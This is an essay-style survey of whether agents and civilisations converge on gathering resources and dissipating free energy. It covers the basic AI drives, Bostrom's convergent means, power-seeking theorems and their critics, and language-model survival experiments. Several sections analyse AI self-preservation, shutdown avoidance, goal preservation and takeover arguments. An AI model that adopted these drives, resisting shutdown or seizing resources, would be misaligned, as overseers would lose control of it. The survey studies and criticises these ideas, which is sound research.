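# Universal instrumental values and entropy production: do advanced civilisations converge on gathering resources and using up free energy?

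## The claim, its origins and the terms it uses

Universal instrumental values are things, such as matter, energy, security and knowledge, that almost any agent would have reason to want, whatever its aims. The agent may be a person, a company, an artificial intelligence (AI) or a civilisation. In the 2000s several writers, mostly on blogs and at small conferences, argued that these things are so widely useful that civilisations with very different aims would behave in much the same way. For example, a civilisation that wanted to cover its planets in gardens and one that wanted to prove theorems would both first need a source of energy.

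People often pair this idea with a stronger one, that evolution, and perhaps physics itself, pushes living things to use up energy as fast as they can. On this view, life and civilisation are above all very good ways of turning useful energy into useless heat. If both ideas were right, one could predict the broad shape of the far future without knowing what anybody in it cared about. But the two are separate, and support for one is not automatically support for the other.

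### Ends and means

A final value is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something it wants because it helps to get something else. The online essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* ("terminal" is another word for final) uses the example of giving penicillin to a sister to save her life. Her life is the final value, and the penicillin is an instrumental value that no one would want if it didn't work. A final value can still be outweighed. Someone who learned that saving the sister would drop the Earth into a black hole would withhold the penicillin, but would still have wanted her to live for her own sake.

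The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Most people want money for what it buys, while a miser wants it for its own sake. A miser and a patient saver can look identical for decades, so observers can't reliably infer an agent's aims from what it collects.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with different final values tend to pursue the same means. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives an exception, an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Convergence can also cause conflict, as when two farmers want the same field.

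### Energy, entropy and waste heat

Energy never disappears, but it does become less useful. *Free Energy and the Meaning of Life* (2010), an essay by the physicist Sean Carroll, explains this with a car engine. Burning petrol leaves the total amount of energy as it was. Some of it moves the car, and the rest goes into noise, heat and exhaust. Free energy is the part that can still do work, and roughly speaking

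F = E − TS

where F is the free energy, E the total energy, T the temperature and S the entropy. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what one sees. A drop of ink in a glass of water starts with low entropy and ends with high entropy, because there are vastly more ways for the ink to be scattered than to be bunched together. As S rises with E and T fixed, F falls. Dissipation is the loss of free energy as heat: a cyclist who brakes at the bottom of a hill ends up with warm brake pads, and nobody can ride back up on the warmth.

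Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not fall, but the law does not determine how fast it rises. Petrol can sit in a tank for years, or burn in seconds if someone drops a match. The entropy production rate measures this speed in watts per kelvin. For example, a 1,000-watt electric heater in a room at 20 °C (293 kelvin) produces entropy at about 1,000/293, or 3.4 watts per kelvin. Any claim that nature prefers fast dissipation is about this rate, so it needs support from outside the second law. Roderick Dewar, Charles Lineweaver and Robert Niven published a book on the search for such support, *Beyond the Second Law*, in 2013.

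Waste heat is the heat that any user of energy must eventually give off. Nearly all the electricity a laptop draws ends up warming the room, whatever the laptop is used for. Civilisations also give off waste heat, so an astronomer can look for the infrared glow of a large one without knowing anything about what it wants.

The standard measure of how "big" a civilisation is comes from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by the power they use. In the version now common, the three types use roughly the power of a planet, a star and a galaxy. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, roughly equivalent to one electric kettle boiling continuously for every person alive. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries nearly nine thousand times as much power, and the Sun's whole output is about 20 trillion times as much. Because the scale measures the power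 a civilisation uses rather than the resources it holds, one that took control of a galaxy and kept its hydrogen in storage would rank low.

### Four claims that writers run together

| Claim | What it is about | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with different aims choose the same means | Choice | Decision theory; experiments on simulated agents and AI systems; calculations of how a far-future civilisation would spend its energy |
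| Competition leaves behind those who gather most | Survival | Models of competition and space settlement; experiments on microbes; measurements of ecosystems and human energy use; astronomical searches |
| Physics favours the fastest dissipation | Matter | Thermodynamic theory; experiments on self-organising matter; measurements of climates |
| We ought to adopt the shared means as ends | Morality | Philosophical argument |

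The claim about choice applies only to agents who have aims and can plan. It would be weakened if capable planners with varied aims regularly had no use for more resources.

Competition can favour civilisations that expand, whether or not any of them plans ahead. Suppose that only one civilisation in a thousand wants to spread and the rest are content to stay at home. The one that spreads may still end up with most of the territory, and expansion would then be found nearly everywhere even though almost no civilisation wanted it at the start. So the claim about survival could be true even if agents' choices do not converge at all. It could also be false when their choices do converge, if defence takes few resources and early settlers cannot dislodge their neighbours.

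The physical claim applies even to things that neither plan nor reproduce, such as whirlpools. A well-known recent form of it comes from the physicist Jeremy England. According to Scientific American, his formula indicates that a group of atoms with an outside source of energy and a surrounding heat bath will often restructure itself to dissipate more and more energy. "Often" makes this a tendency that holds under some conditions, which is much weaker than a law that determines how civilisations develop.

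No measurement could establish the moral claim. Even if every civilisation were using up its star's energy as fast as it could, that would not settle whether doing so was good. Measurements are relevant only indirectly, by showing whether the means in question really are shared and what adopting them would involve.

Astronomical searches jointly test whether civilisations are common, whether they expand, and whether they burn energy openly. A sky without obvious large energy users counts against all three being true together, but it does not show which of them are false.

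### Dawkins's question and Tyler's answer

In 1995, the biologist Richard Dawkins asked what living things appear designed to do, in his *Scientific American* article *God's Utility Function* and his book *River Out of Eden*. A utility function, a term from economics, gives every outcome a number according to how much an agent wants it. Dawkins did not think that nature wants anything. He imagined a divine engineer as a way to work out a machine's purpose from its design. Applied to one species at a time, this method gives contradictory results, because cheetahs appear designed to kill antelopes and antelopes appear designed to starve cheetahs. The contradiction goes away if both bodies serve to copy the DNA inside them, so Dawkins answered that living things appear designed for DNA survival.

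The essayist Tim Tyler, who had been writing about the idea since 2002, gave a different argument in *God's Utility Function*, a video essay with a borrowed title. His argument runs as follows.

Tyler begins by comparing evolution to a gigantic genetic algorithm, the kind of program that breeds and culls candidate solutions to a problem. If evolution is an optimiser, it must be optimising something. That could be DNA, but Tyler points out that every new genome comes with a new body and a new metabolism, so metabolisms multiply exactly as fast as genes. A metabolism takes in something ordered, runs it through an engine, uses the power to grow and reproduce, and excretes degraded waste. Trees race each other upwards to reach the sunlight first, and rain forests degrade a great deal of it. Tyler sees the engineers building the experimental fusion reactor ITER in France as extending the same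 process to a new fuel.

One of Tyler's illustrations is weak. He says that life makes the Earth behave more like a black body (a perfect absorber and emitter of radiation) than the Moon does, but the Earth reflects nearly a third of the sunlight that falls on it, while the Moon reflects only about a ninth. The Earth does give off its heat at a lower temperature than the sunlit side of the Moon, which supports Tyler's case, but air, oceans and a faster spin would cause much of that difference even on a lifeless planet.

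Tyler then goes beyond biology. Flames start other flames and seed crystals start other crystals, a crude reproduction without genes. He summarises Roderick Dewar's statistical argument that high-entropy states far outnumber low-entropy ones, so a system that changes at random will probably move towards them. In this view, living things are self-organising systems that acquired a memory, and selection has built up the skills of those that degraded the available order first and best. In *Meteorology*, a companion page, Tyler ranks intelligence highest among the things that dissipate energy. Turbulent fluids do this well, but only living things look for fuel, and most of the technologies that find and tap new sources require intelligence to develop.

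That leaves two quantities that evolution seems to maximise, DNA survival and entropy production. Tyler takes the expected utility theorem to show that when a system appears to maximise two things, one can look for a single maximand, the quantity it really maximises. He chooses entropy production because it explains roughly what DNA survival explains and much more, including flames and rivers. On this view, genes are "implementation details", the machinery organisms use to produce entropy.

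The essay depends on this step, and I̶t̶ does not hold.

The theorem, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, shows that an agent whose choices among gambles are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a single function. The theorem doesn't imply that evolution is such an agent, or identify the function if it is. How widely a principle applies is also a poor guide to how well it explains a particular case. Gravity acts on more things than natural selection does, but natural selection is the better explanation of a cheetah's legs.

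Critics raised the gravity objection with Tyler online. He answered complaints of this sort by saying that they confused his principle with the second law. He meant that entropy rises as fast as it can, not merely that it rises. This correction is fair, and it makes the principle a testable claim about rates. Testing it against Dawkins's answer requires cases where producing entropy and preserving genes call for different behaviour.

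Tyler gives such cases himself. He admits that Dewar's mechanism involves no foresight, whereas living things store resources in fat, batteries and reservoirs against later shortages, and have brains that help them look ahead. He therefore treats Dewar's version as the special case for systems without brains. But the admission weakens his position more than this suggests. A bear that lays down fat in autumn is holding back energy it has already captured. A forest fire turns wood into heat far faster than the living forest does, so if organisms maximised their entropy production from moment to moment, we would not expect redwoods to have thick bark that protects them from fire.

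One can defend the principle by counting total dissipation over a long period, since a tree that survives the fire will go on dissipating sunlight for centuries. But this is a different principle, and somebody has to choose the period. Over long enough periods, an organism would best satisfy it by surviving and multiplying, which is roughly what Dawkins said.

Tyler is more cautious on other pages. In *More to life than power?*, he imagines a planet with two kinds of microscopic plant, one with better chlorophyll and the other better at building structures. The builders may grow taller than their rivals and take the light, although they use it less efficiently. He expects a plant with both advantages to win eventually, and concludes that the rule is only a long-term statistical tendency. He also allows that some self-organising systems may not fit the scheme very well, because it relies on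 selection among variants and not every such system has any. Ilya Prigogine's theorem of *minimum* entropy production seems to contradict Tyler's principle, but he relies on Dewar's statement that it is a special case.

### The same list under several names

The other strand began with ideas about minds, mostly imagined artificial ones. As early as 2001, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the word "convergent" in his book-length report *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* for subgoals that many different goals share. He warned that a subgoal gains no special authority from being shared.

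The term "basic AI drives" comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The paper was posted online on 30 November 2007 and revised the following January. He presented it at a conference in Memphis on 3 March 2008 and later posted the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal will try to improve itself, protect itself and gather resources. He offered this forecast as a warning of what such systems will do if their designers take no precautions.

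The phrase "universal instrumental values" comes from Roko Mijic, then a mathematics student at Cambridge, who was using it on his blog by 2008. He went further than Omohundro and proposed that people should adopt these values as ends. A commenter pointed out that an agent who wants more pleasure in the world and an agent who wants more suffering will each seek power, but neither wants the other to have it. Mijic qualified his claim in reply, saying he had meant a large set of agents each considered on its own, which means that they use the same means but don't share a project.

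Richard Hollerith, who commented as Richard_Hollerith2, gave one of the most concrete lists. Take one agent that wants as many novel experiences as possible in its region of space, and another that wants as many gold atoms. Their opening moves, he argued, will be the same:

- secure a supply of electricity and whatever else the agent needs to keep running;
- get control over its own intelligence, which probably means learning to rewrite its own source code reliably;
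- survey any other optimising agents nearby, work out how far their goals clash with its own and how well they can compete, and negotiate where a fight would leave both worse off;
- check its model of reality and extend it, for instance to physics in extreme gravity, or to whether the constants of nature are the same ten billion light years away.

Hollerith noted that other people called these things "universal" or "common" instrumental values. He used his own term, "goal system zero", for the ideal that everyone should pursue them as ends in themselves. He said he converted to this ideal in 1992 and credited an author named Garcia with promoting the same ethical system for some thirty years, so the ideal is much older than the online debate. Hollerith later wrote of his loyalty to it in the past tense, and Mijic also changed his mind.

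In 2008 Tyler said that "universal instrumental values", "basic AI drives", "goal system zero" and "God's utility function" all seemed to be names for one idea, and that he was pleased several people had arrived at it separately. Their lists were similar, but Omohundro was predicting how machines would behave, Mijic and Hollerith were recommending a way to live, and Tyler was describing what he took to be a tendency of matter.

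### Having energy and burning it

The two strands also differ over what an agent is supposed to do with its resources. Hollerith's agent wants a reliable *supply* of electricity. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro 2008, conference proceedings version) ends its list with a drive to acquire resources and a drive to use them efficiently. An agent with both drives will dissipate less energy per task, just as an efficient car uses less petrol for the same journey, but it may take on more tasks. Whether its total consumption rises or falls therefore depends on what it wants and how much is left to do, as well as on these drives.

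Tyler overlooks this difference when he credits Alfred Lotka, the American scientist who wrote on energy and evolution in 1922, with the proposition that living systems maximise entropy production. The passage from Lotka that Tyler reproduces on another page of his site, The Origin of Life's *Why?*, is about capturing energy and directing it "into channels favourable to the preservation of the species". In Lotka's account, organisms succeed by capturing a lot of energy and using it well, and the waste heat that always results is a by-product. *Thermoeconomics* (2002), a paper in the *Journal of Bioeconomics*, similarly argues against explaining evolution by the second law, and proposes to understand the role of energy through economic criteria such as productivity.

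Some final values require an agent to leave free energy unspent. The usual example in this literature is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and would defeat its purpose by melting them down for a last bit of power. Tyler himself observed in an online discussion that an ecosystem leaves as little usable order behind as it can, while a paperclip maximiser would presumably try to leave paperclips.

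The claim involves three separate quantities: how much free energy an agent controls, how fast it uses it, and how much it will have used by the end. Instrumental convergence is directly about control. The maximum entropy production principle is about speed. It is the disputed claim that systems away from equilibrium settle where entropy production is as high as their constraints allow. Competition could connect control to speed, because an agent has little reason to save free energy that a rival can take. Decay could connect them too, because a store that leaks is worth using early. An agent with no rivals and a store that doesn't leak has reason to take everything soon but use it slowly, so its galaxy could look dark from Earth.

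## Decision theory: why different goals call for the same means

In 2008, Omohundro argued that a machine pursuing any goal would study its own workings and improve them, because a better machine would get more done. It would also clarify its goals and turn them into a utility function, because an agent with confused goals wastes resources. For example, an agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea would pay a little for each swap and end up with the drink it started with. The machine would protect itself because a wrecked machine achieves nothing, and it would gather resources because nearly every project takes matter and energy. Omohundro allowed that some exceptional systems would want to alter their own utility functions.

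Four years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument the form that most later writers discuss, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He first proposed that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. A highly intelligent machine might, for example, want only to count grains of sand. He argued that we could still predict some of its behaviour, because certain means would raise its chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations, and he inferred that many intelligent agents would pursue those means. He listed five and noted when the reason for pursuing each would no longer apply.

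| Means | Why most goals call for it | Where the reason gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in existence | An agent that still exists later can go on working for its goal | Software that can copy itself need not protect any one copy |
| Keeping its present final goals | A future self with other goals would work for those instead | An agent may adopt promise-keeping as a final goal so that others will trade with it |
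| Better thinking and more information | Better decisions succeed more often | Thinking has costs: a sea squirt digests part of its brain once it has settled on a rock |
| Better technology | The same inputs yield more | A world government may avoid tools that rebels could use |
| More resources | They supply material for building, computing and defence | Collecting them may cost too much, or rivals may already hold them |

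The conditions on resources matter most here. Bostrom's forecast of unlimited expansion assumes technology mature enough to turn plain matter and energy into whatever the agent values. It also assumes that acquiring resources takes little effort, because an agent could launch one von Neumann probe (a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material) and let the copies do the rest. His main case is a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals. Under these conditions, even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have a use for distant stars, since it could turn them into defences for the planet or into computers for planning what to do there. Expansion may not be worthwhile without the technology, and a late starter with rivals of similar strength may find nothing left to settle. Bostrom admitted that nobody yet fully understands how the possibility of such rivals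 changes the reasoning.

### Two doors

We can predict an agent's choice without knowing the goal behind it. Suppose an agent can go through only one of two doors. The red door leads to a garden. The blue door leads to a corridor where the agent can pick a library, a concert hall or an observatory. If we know nothing about the agent's tastes, each of the four places is equally likely to be its favourite. An agent that knows its own tastes will therefore choose the blue door with probability 3/4, because three of the four places are behind it.

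To see how much the extra rooms are worth, suppose the agent values each place at a number drawn at random between 0 and 1. The highest of n such numbers is on average n/(n + 1), so the red door is worth 1/2 and the blue door 3/4. A door to a thousand rooms would be worth 0.999, so most of the benefit of having options comes from the first few.

The advantage exists only if the agent can choose among the three rooms. If a lottery assigned the room, an agent with random tastes would be equally likely to prefer the garden or the lottery.

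### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a general version of the result. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in machine learning with a finite set of states, actions that move the agent from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A reward t steps away counts γ^t times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for a more patient agent. A policy assigns an action to each state, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more discounted reward.

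"Power" in the theorem means the ability to achieve many different goals. For a state s it is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, V\* is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect from s onwards if R were its goal, and E takes the average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite for very patient agents. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a state in which the agent is switched off for good has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state where the agent can stay or move permanently to one neighbour has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

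The theorem holds even when rewards are not evenly distributed. For any reward function, Turner and colleagues considered every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. For instance, there are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the garden and the three rooms, and 18 of them put the largest reward behind the blue door. Suppose one action offers a copy of everything another action offers, and perhaps more. Whenever a shuffle favours the action with fewer options, swapping the matching rewards gives a shuffle that favours the action with more. So at least as many shuffles favour the action with more options as favour the other. This is what "most" means in the theorem's claim that most goals favour keeping options open.

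That result holds for every discount factor, but it requires symmetries that few environments have. A companion theorem covers many more environments, but only for γ = 1, where the agent cares only about its average reward over an endless future. Such agents tend to go where they have more states to settle in. Being switched off is a single state that the agent can't leave, so avoiding it is optimal under most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other possibilities open. Staying alive is therefore best under most ways of rewarding the screens, including ways unrelated to the usual score.

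The original proofs concern agents that act optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends them to any decision rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. The extension works because swapping the agent's goals also swaps its choices.

Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that very patient agents gather resources. Their mathematics also gives no support to the idea that agents should burn energy quickly. In one of their examples, a robot crosses a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase is irreversible, so optimal policies tend not to break it straight away. Burning fuel is also irreversible, while an agent that saves its fuel can still burn it later. Most goals require spending some free energy eventually, but a preference for keeping options open is a reason to save it until then.

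### Worth having and worth getting

Bostrom argues from what would help an agent to what the agent will try to get. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that this doesn't follow. A billion dollars would help him with his aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take up his time and probably fail. He also imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would only delay the delivery.

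The two doors show how quickly costs add up. Let the blue door charge a fee c, measured on the same scale from 0 to 1 as the rooms. The probability that the agent chooses blue is then

P(blue) = 3/4 − c + c⁴/4

It is 65 per cent with a fee of 0.1, 50 per cent with a fee of 0.25, and 27 per cent with a fee of 0.5. So a fee equal to a quarter of the difference in value between the worst and best possible rooms cancels the whole advantage.

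One reply is that acquiring resources would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is assuming something about its desires. Gallow's answer is only partly convincing. Better engineering can reduce the metal a probe needs, whatever the agent wants. But how much the agent minds the delay, or the loss of other uses for the metal, does depend on its desires.

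Gallow then draws an agent's desires at random and asks which choices become more likely than chance. In a single choice between two acts, with nothing to decide afterwards, neither act has an advantage. He does find three tendencies:

- Agents somewhat favour acts that leave less to chance.
- In many simple cases they favour keeping their present desires.
- They favour acts that give them more choices later, which is the blue door again.

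He finds no general tendency towards survival, technology or resources. He uses a game of Russian roulette to show why having more choices is not the same as being safe. If an agent declines to play, it lives and the game ends, but if it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Since playing may lead to many further choices, an agent with random desires will probably play.

This example counts against Bostrom's claim that most agents would try to stay in existence, but not against the power-seeking theorem, because the agent plays to keep more choices open, which is the tendency the theorem describes. The example also shows how odd random desires are. The agent has separate preferences about stopping after two rounds and after three, and these matter to it as much as being alive. Few evolved creatures, or machines that anyone would build, have desires like that.

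Even the claim that agents tend to keep their goals is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

### Where goals come from

David Thorstad, another philosopher, has a different objection, that we can learn little about actual agents by counting possible goals. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raises five challenges to the theorems, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many will pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also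 cares about other people and the law. Agents with several goals will often refuse a means to one goal if it would sacrifice the others.

He is arguing against the claim that AI will take over. The claim that civilisations converge on gathering resources is less extreme, and his second claim would be enough to support it. To show that they also use up all the free energy they can reach, we would need an argument about how far agents will go.

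Thorstad also objects to using the number of states to predict what agents prefer. Suppose a designer replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep. The agent can move freely inside Dreamland but cannot leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If a defender accepts this, the danger has an easy fix. If the defender replies that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents prefer, and the argument about shutdown fails too.

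I think this objection succeeds against any simple count, because whether two states really differ depends on what the agent cares about. The theorem was supposed to hold without that information.

The shuffling is open to a similar objection. Suppose somebody values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a robber, but this doesn't mean the helper was close to becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of shuffles that favour crime without making the helper any more dangerous. Turner and colleagues conceded that some shuffles are likelier than others because designers try to specify good rewards, but replied that it may still be hard to specify rewards that avoid the problem. How far training narrows the range of goals in practice is an empirical question.

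### Goals that are easily satisfied

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. Acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal compared with acquiring none, but this makes an agent dangerous only if those are its only options, and a guaranteed basic income would give it another. The worrying comparison is between extreme and moderate resources, and for many goals extreme resources are no better. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

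We can put this into the two-door example. Suppose the agent finds each place good enough with probability p, and doesn't care which good-enough place it gets. The probability that it strictly prefers the blue door is

(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − p)³)

For an agent that is easy to satisfy, with p = 0.9, this is about 10 per cent. Nine in ten such agents are satisfied with the garden and will go there if the blue door carries any fee, however small.

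Bostrom had anticipated a goal of this kind. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then use further resources to check its count, and keep checking for as long as it had nothing better to do. This argument works if checking uses nothing the agent values. Suppose instead that the agent begins with a one-in-ten doubt, that each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, and that each check uses resources worth a billionth of the value of the whole goal. The ninth check is then not worth making. If each check used a thousandth of those resources, the agent would make only three more checks.

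For other goals, the benefit of each extra unit falls more slowly. If the benefit of an extra unit of defence is inversely proportional to the square of the amount already built, a thousandfold cut in the resources needed per unit makes the agent build about 32 times as much. So when each unit takes fewer resources, an agent may expand vastly or only add a few more checks, depending on its goal.

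Some goals have no natural limit. An agent that wants as many paperclips, theorems or happy lives as possible can always use another star. Such a goal can dominate an agent's use of resources even when the agent has many other goals. Someone with twenty modest wishes and a mild taste for more and more theorems will satisfy the twenty wishes and then use whatever resources are left for theorems, provided that this barely interferes with the modest wishes. This seems to me the best answer to Sharadin, because it requires only that an agent with great abilities has at least one insatiable goal, not that most goals are insatiable.

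### Impatience

Turner and colleagues noted that at γ = 0, when the agent looks only one step ahead, neither side of a choice like ours has an advantage if the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution. Between no patience and complete patience the effect is gradual. Suppose the garden is open now but the rooms behind the blue door open only after T years, and the agent multiplies the value of everything by γ for each year of waiting. The probability that it chooses blue is then

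P(blue) = (3/4) × γ^T

With γ = 0.95, the agent becomes more likely to take the garden once the wait for the rooms reaches eight years. With γ = 0.99, the wait must reach about forty years. Adding rooms can offset only a limited wait. With n rooms the 3/4 becomes n/(n + 1), which stays below 1, so at γ = 0.95 even infinitely many rooms could not make up for a fourteen-year wait.

One might conclude that an impatient agent would sooner or later stop expanding, because discounting shrinks future gains exponentially while territory grows much more slowly. Bostrom pointed out a mistake in this. The cost of launching a probe in 100 million years shrinks by the same factor as the gains from it, so an agent that finds expansion worthwhile today will find it worthwhile then too. What counts is the gap of d years between paying a cost c and receiving a benefit v. The launch pays if

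γ^d × v > c

With a yearly discount factor of γ = 0.99, the benefit of a ten-year trip to a nearby star keeps 90 per cent of its value. A thousand-year voyage is worthwhile only if the benefit is about 23,000 times what the agent gives up to launch it. So a fairly impatient agent might spread from star to star for ever and still refuse to cross a wide gap.

### What survives the objections

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney tries to identify what is true in the thesis. He assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and whose goals are random in a weak sense: no outcome is treated specially, no set of preferences is ruled out in advance, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

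If one position allows everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to reach it. Survival fits this pattern fairly well, because a living agent could usually do nothing and get the same result as a dead one. Free information fits too, since the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney is more cautious about money and energy, because treating them as useful for every possible end idealises them a good deal.

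He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of all random agents. The four places from our example show why. Suppose one position lets the agent veto one place before a fair lottery picks among the other three. Another lets it raise one place's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

| Agent | Chance of a good result with the veto | Chance of a good result with the boost |
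|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: dislikes one place, likes three | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: likes one place, dislikes three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the veto, while the hard-to-please agent prefers the boost. Neither position is simply more powerful, and nobody can predict which one a random agent will choose without knowing something about how it got its goals.

The difficulty shrinks when an agent can get nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find that tempting unless it required large sacrifices or they already expected to do very well without it. In a crowded world, where even the strongest agents can't expect to gain that much power and trying is risky, Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis may have rather little predictive power. This agrees with Bostrom's conditions. The decision-theoretic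 case is strongest for an agent with no rivals and weakens once other agents can make expansion difficult or risky.

### A civilisation is not one agent

All these results concern an agent with a single utility function. A civilisation generally has none. Suppose three equally large groups vote on what to do with a new planet:

- the first prefers forests to cities and cities to telescopes;
- the second prefers cities to telescopes and telescopes to forests;
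- the third prefers telescopes to forests and forests to cities.

In a civilisation that decides by majority vote, one majority could prefer forests to cities, another cities to telescopes, and a third telescopes to forests. The civilisation's preferences would then form a cycle, like those of the agent that keeps paying to swap its drinks, and no theorem about maximising expected utility would apply to it directly.

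Yet all three groups might vote to acquire the planet if they can divide it, since each wants a share for its own purposes. Whether the civilisation acts on that agreement depends on its institutions as well as its members' goals. Suppose there are twenty groups, and each independently has a 3/4 chance of favouring expansion, as with the blue door. Under majority rule, the civilisation expands about 99 times in 100. If every group has a veto, it expands about 3 times in 1,000.

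Real groups wouldn't be independent. They share a history, teach one another's children and copy one another's tastes, so a whole civilisation might be easy to satisfy, or hard to satisfy.

The agent in the theorems expects to have the same goal for ever, but a civilisation consists of generations that may not agree. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that its successors permanently abandon its aims, and it sees no value in what they would do instead. It would then value resources arriving in a thousand years as little as an agent with γ = 0.99 would. A civilisation could therefore act as if it were impatient even if all its members were perfectly patient.

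Institutions can also make expansion more likely. If any group may leave and settle elsewhere without permission, a small minority is enough for expansion, just as among rival civilisations. If there are a thousand independent groups, each with a 1 per cent chance of wanting to leave, the chance that at least one leaves is over 99.99 per cent.

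## Experiments on simulated agents and AI systems

Few experiments test whether agents gather resources or protect themselves without being told to. An early and much-publicised one used simulated discs and poles. Most later ones use language models, which are trained first to continue human writing and then to follow instructions.

### Objects that keep their futures open

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, invented a force that pushes an object towards places from which its future could go in many different ways. Their version of entropy counts the paths the object could take over the next τ seconds, not its possible arrangements now:

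S(X, τ) = −k ∫ P(path | X) ln P(path | X)

F(X, τ) = T ∇S(X, τ)

Here X is the object's present state, P(path | X) is the probability of each path from there, k is a physical constant, and the integral runs over all paths. S is large when many paths are about equally likely. The force F points in the direction in which S rises fastest, and T sets its strength. Without randomness, only one path leads from each state, and the force disappears.

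They applied the force to four simulated systems:

- A particle in a box moved to the middle, as far as it could get from the walls.
- A cart swung up a pole that hung from it and kept it upright, a position from which the pole can easily reach any other angle.
- A disc too wide for a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed a third disc stuck inside.
- Two discs in separate compartments pulled both ends of a string at the same moment and brought an object within reach.

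The last two resemble puzzles that biologists set for crows, chimpanzees and elephants. But Wissner-Gross and Freer built a preference for keeping options open into their simulations, whereas the power-seeking theorem derives one. The science writer Philip Ball (2013) pointed out that the particles have no real reason to obey such a force. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that natural selection might favour things that behave as if they obeyed it, but their simulations did not test this.

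They also described the force as extending maximum entropy production from the present moment to a longer period. But S measures the variety of possible paths, and a cart that holds a pole upright doesn't necessarily give off more heat than one that lets it spin.

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the formula gives no force in the box and pole simulations. A walker on an endless road might toss a coin every second to decide whether to step left or right. Over ten seconds there are 1,024 equally likely paths, wherever the walk begins, so S is the same everywhere and has no slope. The random kicks in the simulations also had the same strength everywhere. A cliff would make S vary, because a walker who starts one step from the edge has only 252 paths that avoid falling off. But the simulated objects bounced off their walls, and Kappen argued that bouncing leaves S unchanged. He allowed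 that hidden variables might explain the tool and string puzzles. The disagreement may come down to the derivation in *Causal Entropic Forces*, which gives zero probability to any path that leaves the permitted region and so treats the boundary more like a cliff than a wall.

Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, called the central claim about adaptive behaviour "only partially true". Gary Marcus and Ernie Davis criticised the work in the *New Yorker*. Ball first objected to their criticism, but in *Stuck in the middle again* (2013) he concluded that they were mainly criticising claims Wissner-Gross had made elsewhere, especially in a video for his start-up, Entropica.

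*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes agents that act to keep their future actions and states as varied as possible. For them, food is only a means to keep moving. They also avoid death because no further paths lead out of it, as *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) explains. Survival is an instrumental value for these agents, but they all have the same final goal, which the researchers chose.

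### A grid with food and death

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tests eight language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents that compete for food. On a 30-by-30 grid, an agent uses one unit of energy to stay put and two to move, gains 50 from a square with food, and dies when its energy runs out. It can also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The models received these rules but no goal.

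Where food was plentiful, agents ate and reproduced. GPT-4.1-mini agents stayed in the rich patches once they had enough, much like Sharadin's easily satisfied agents, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

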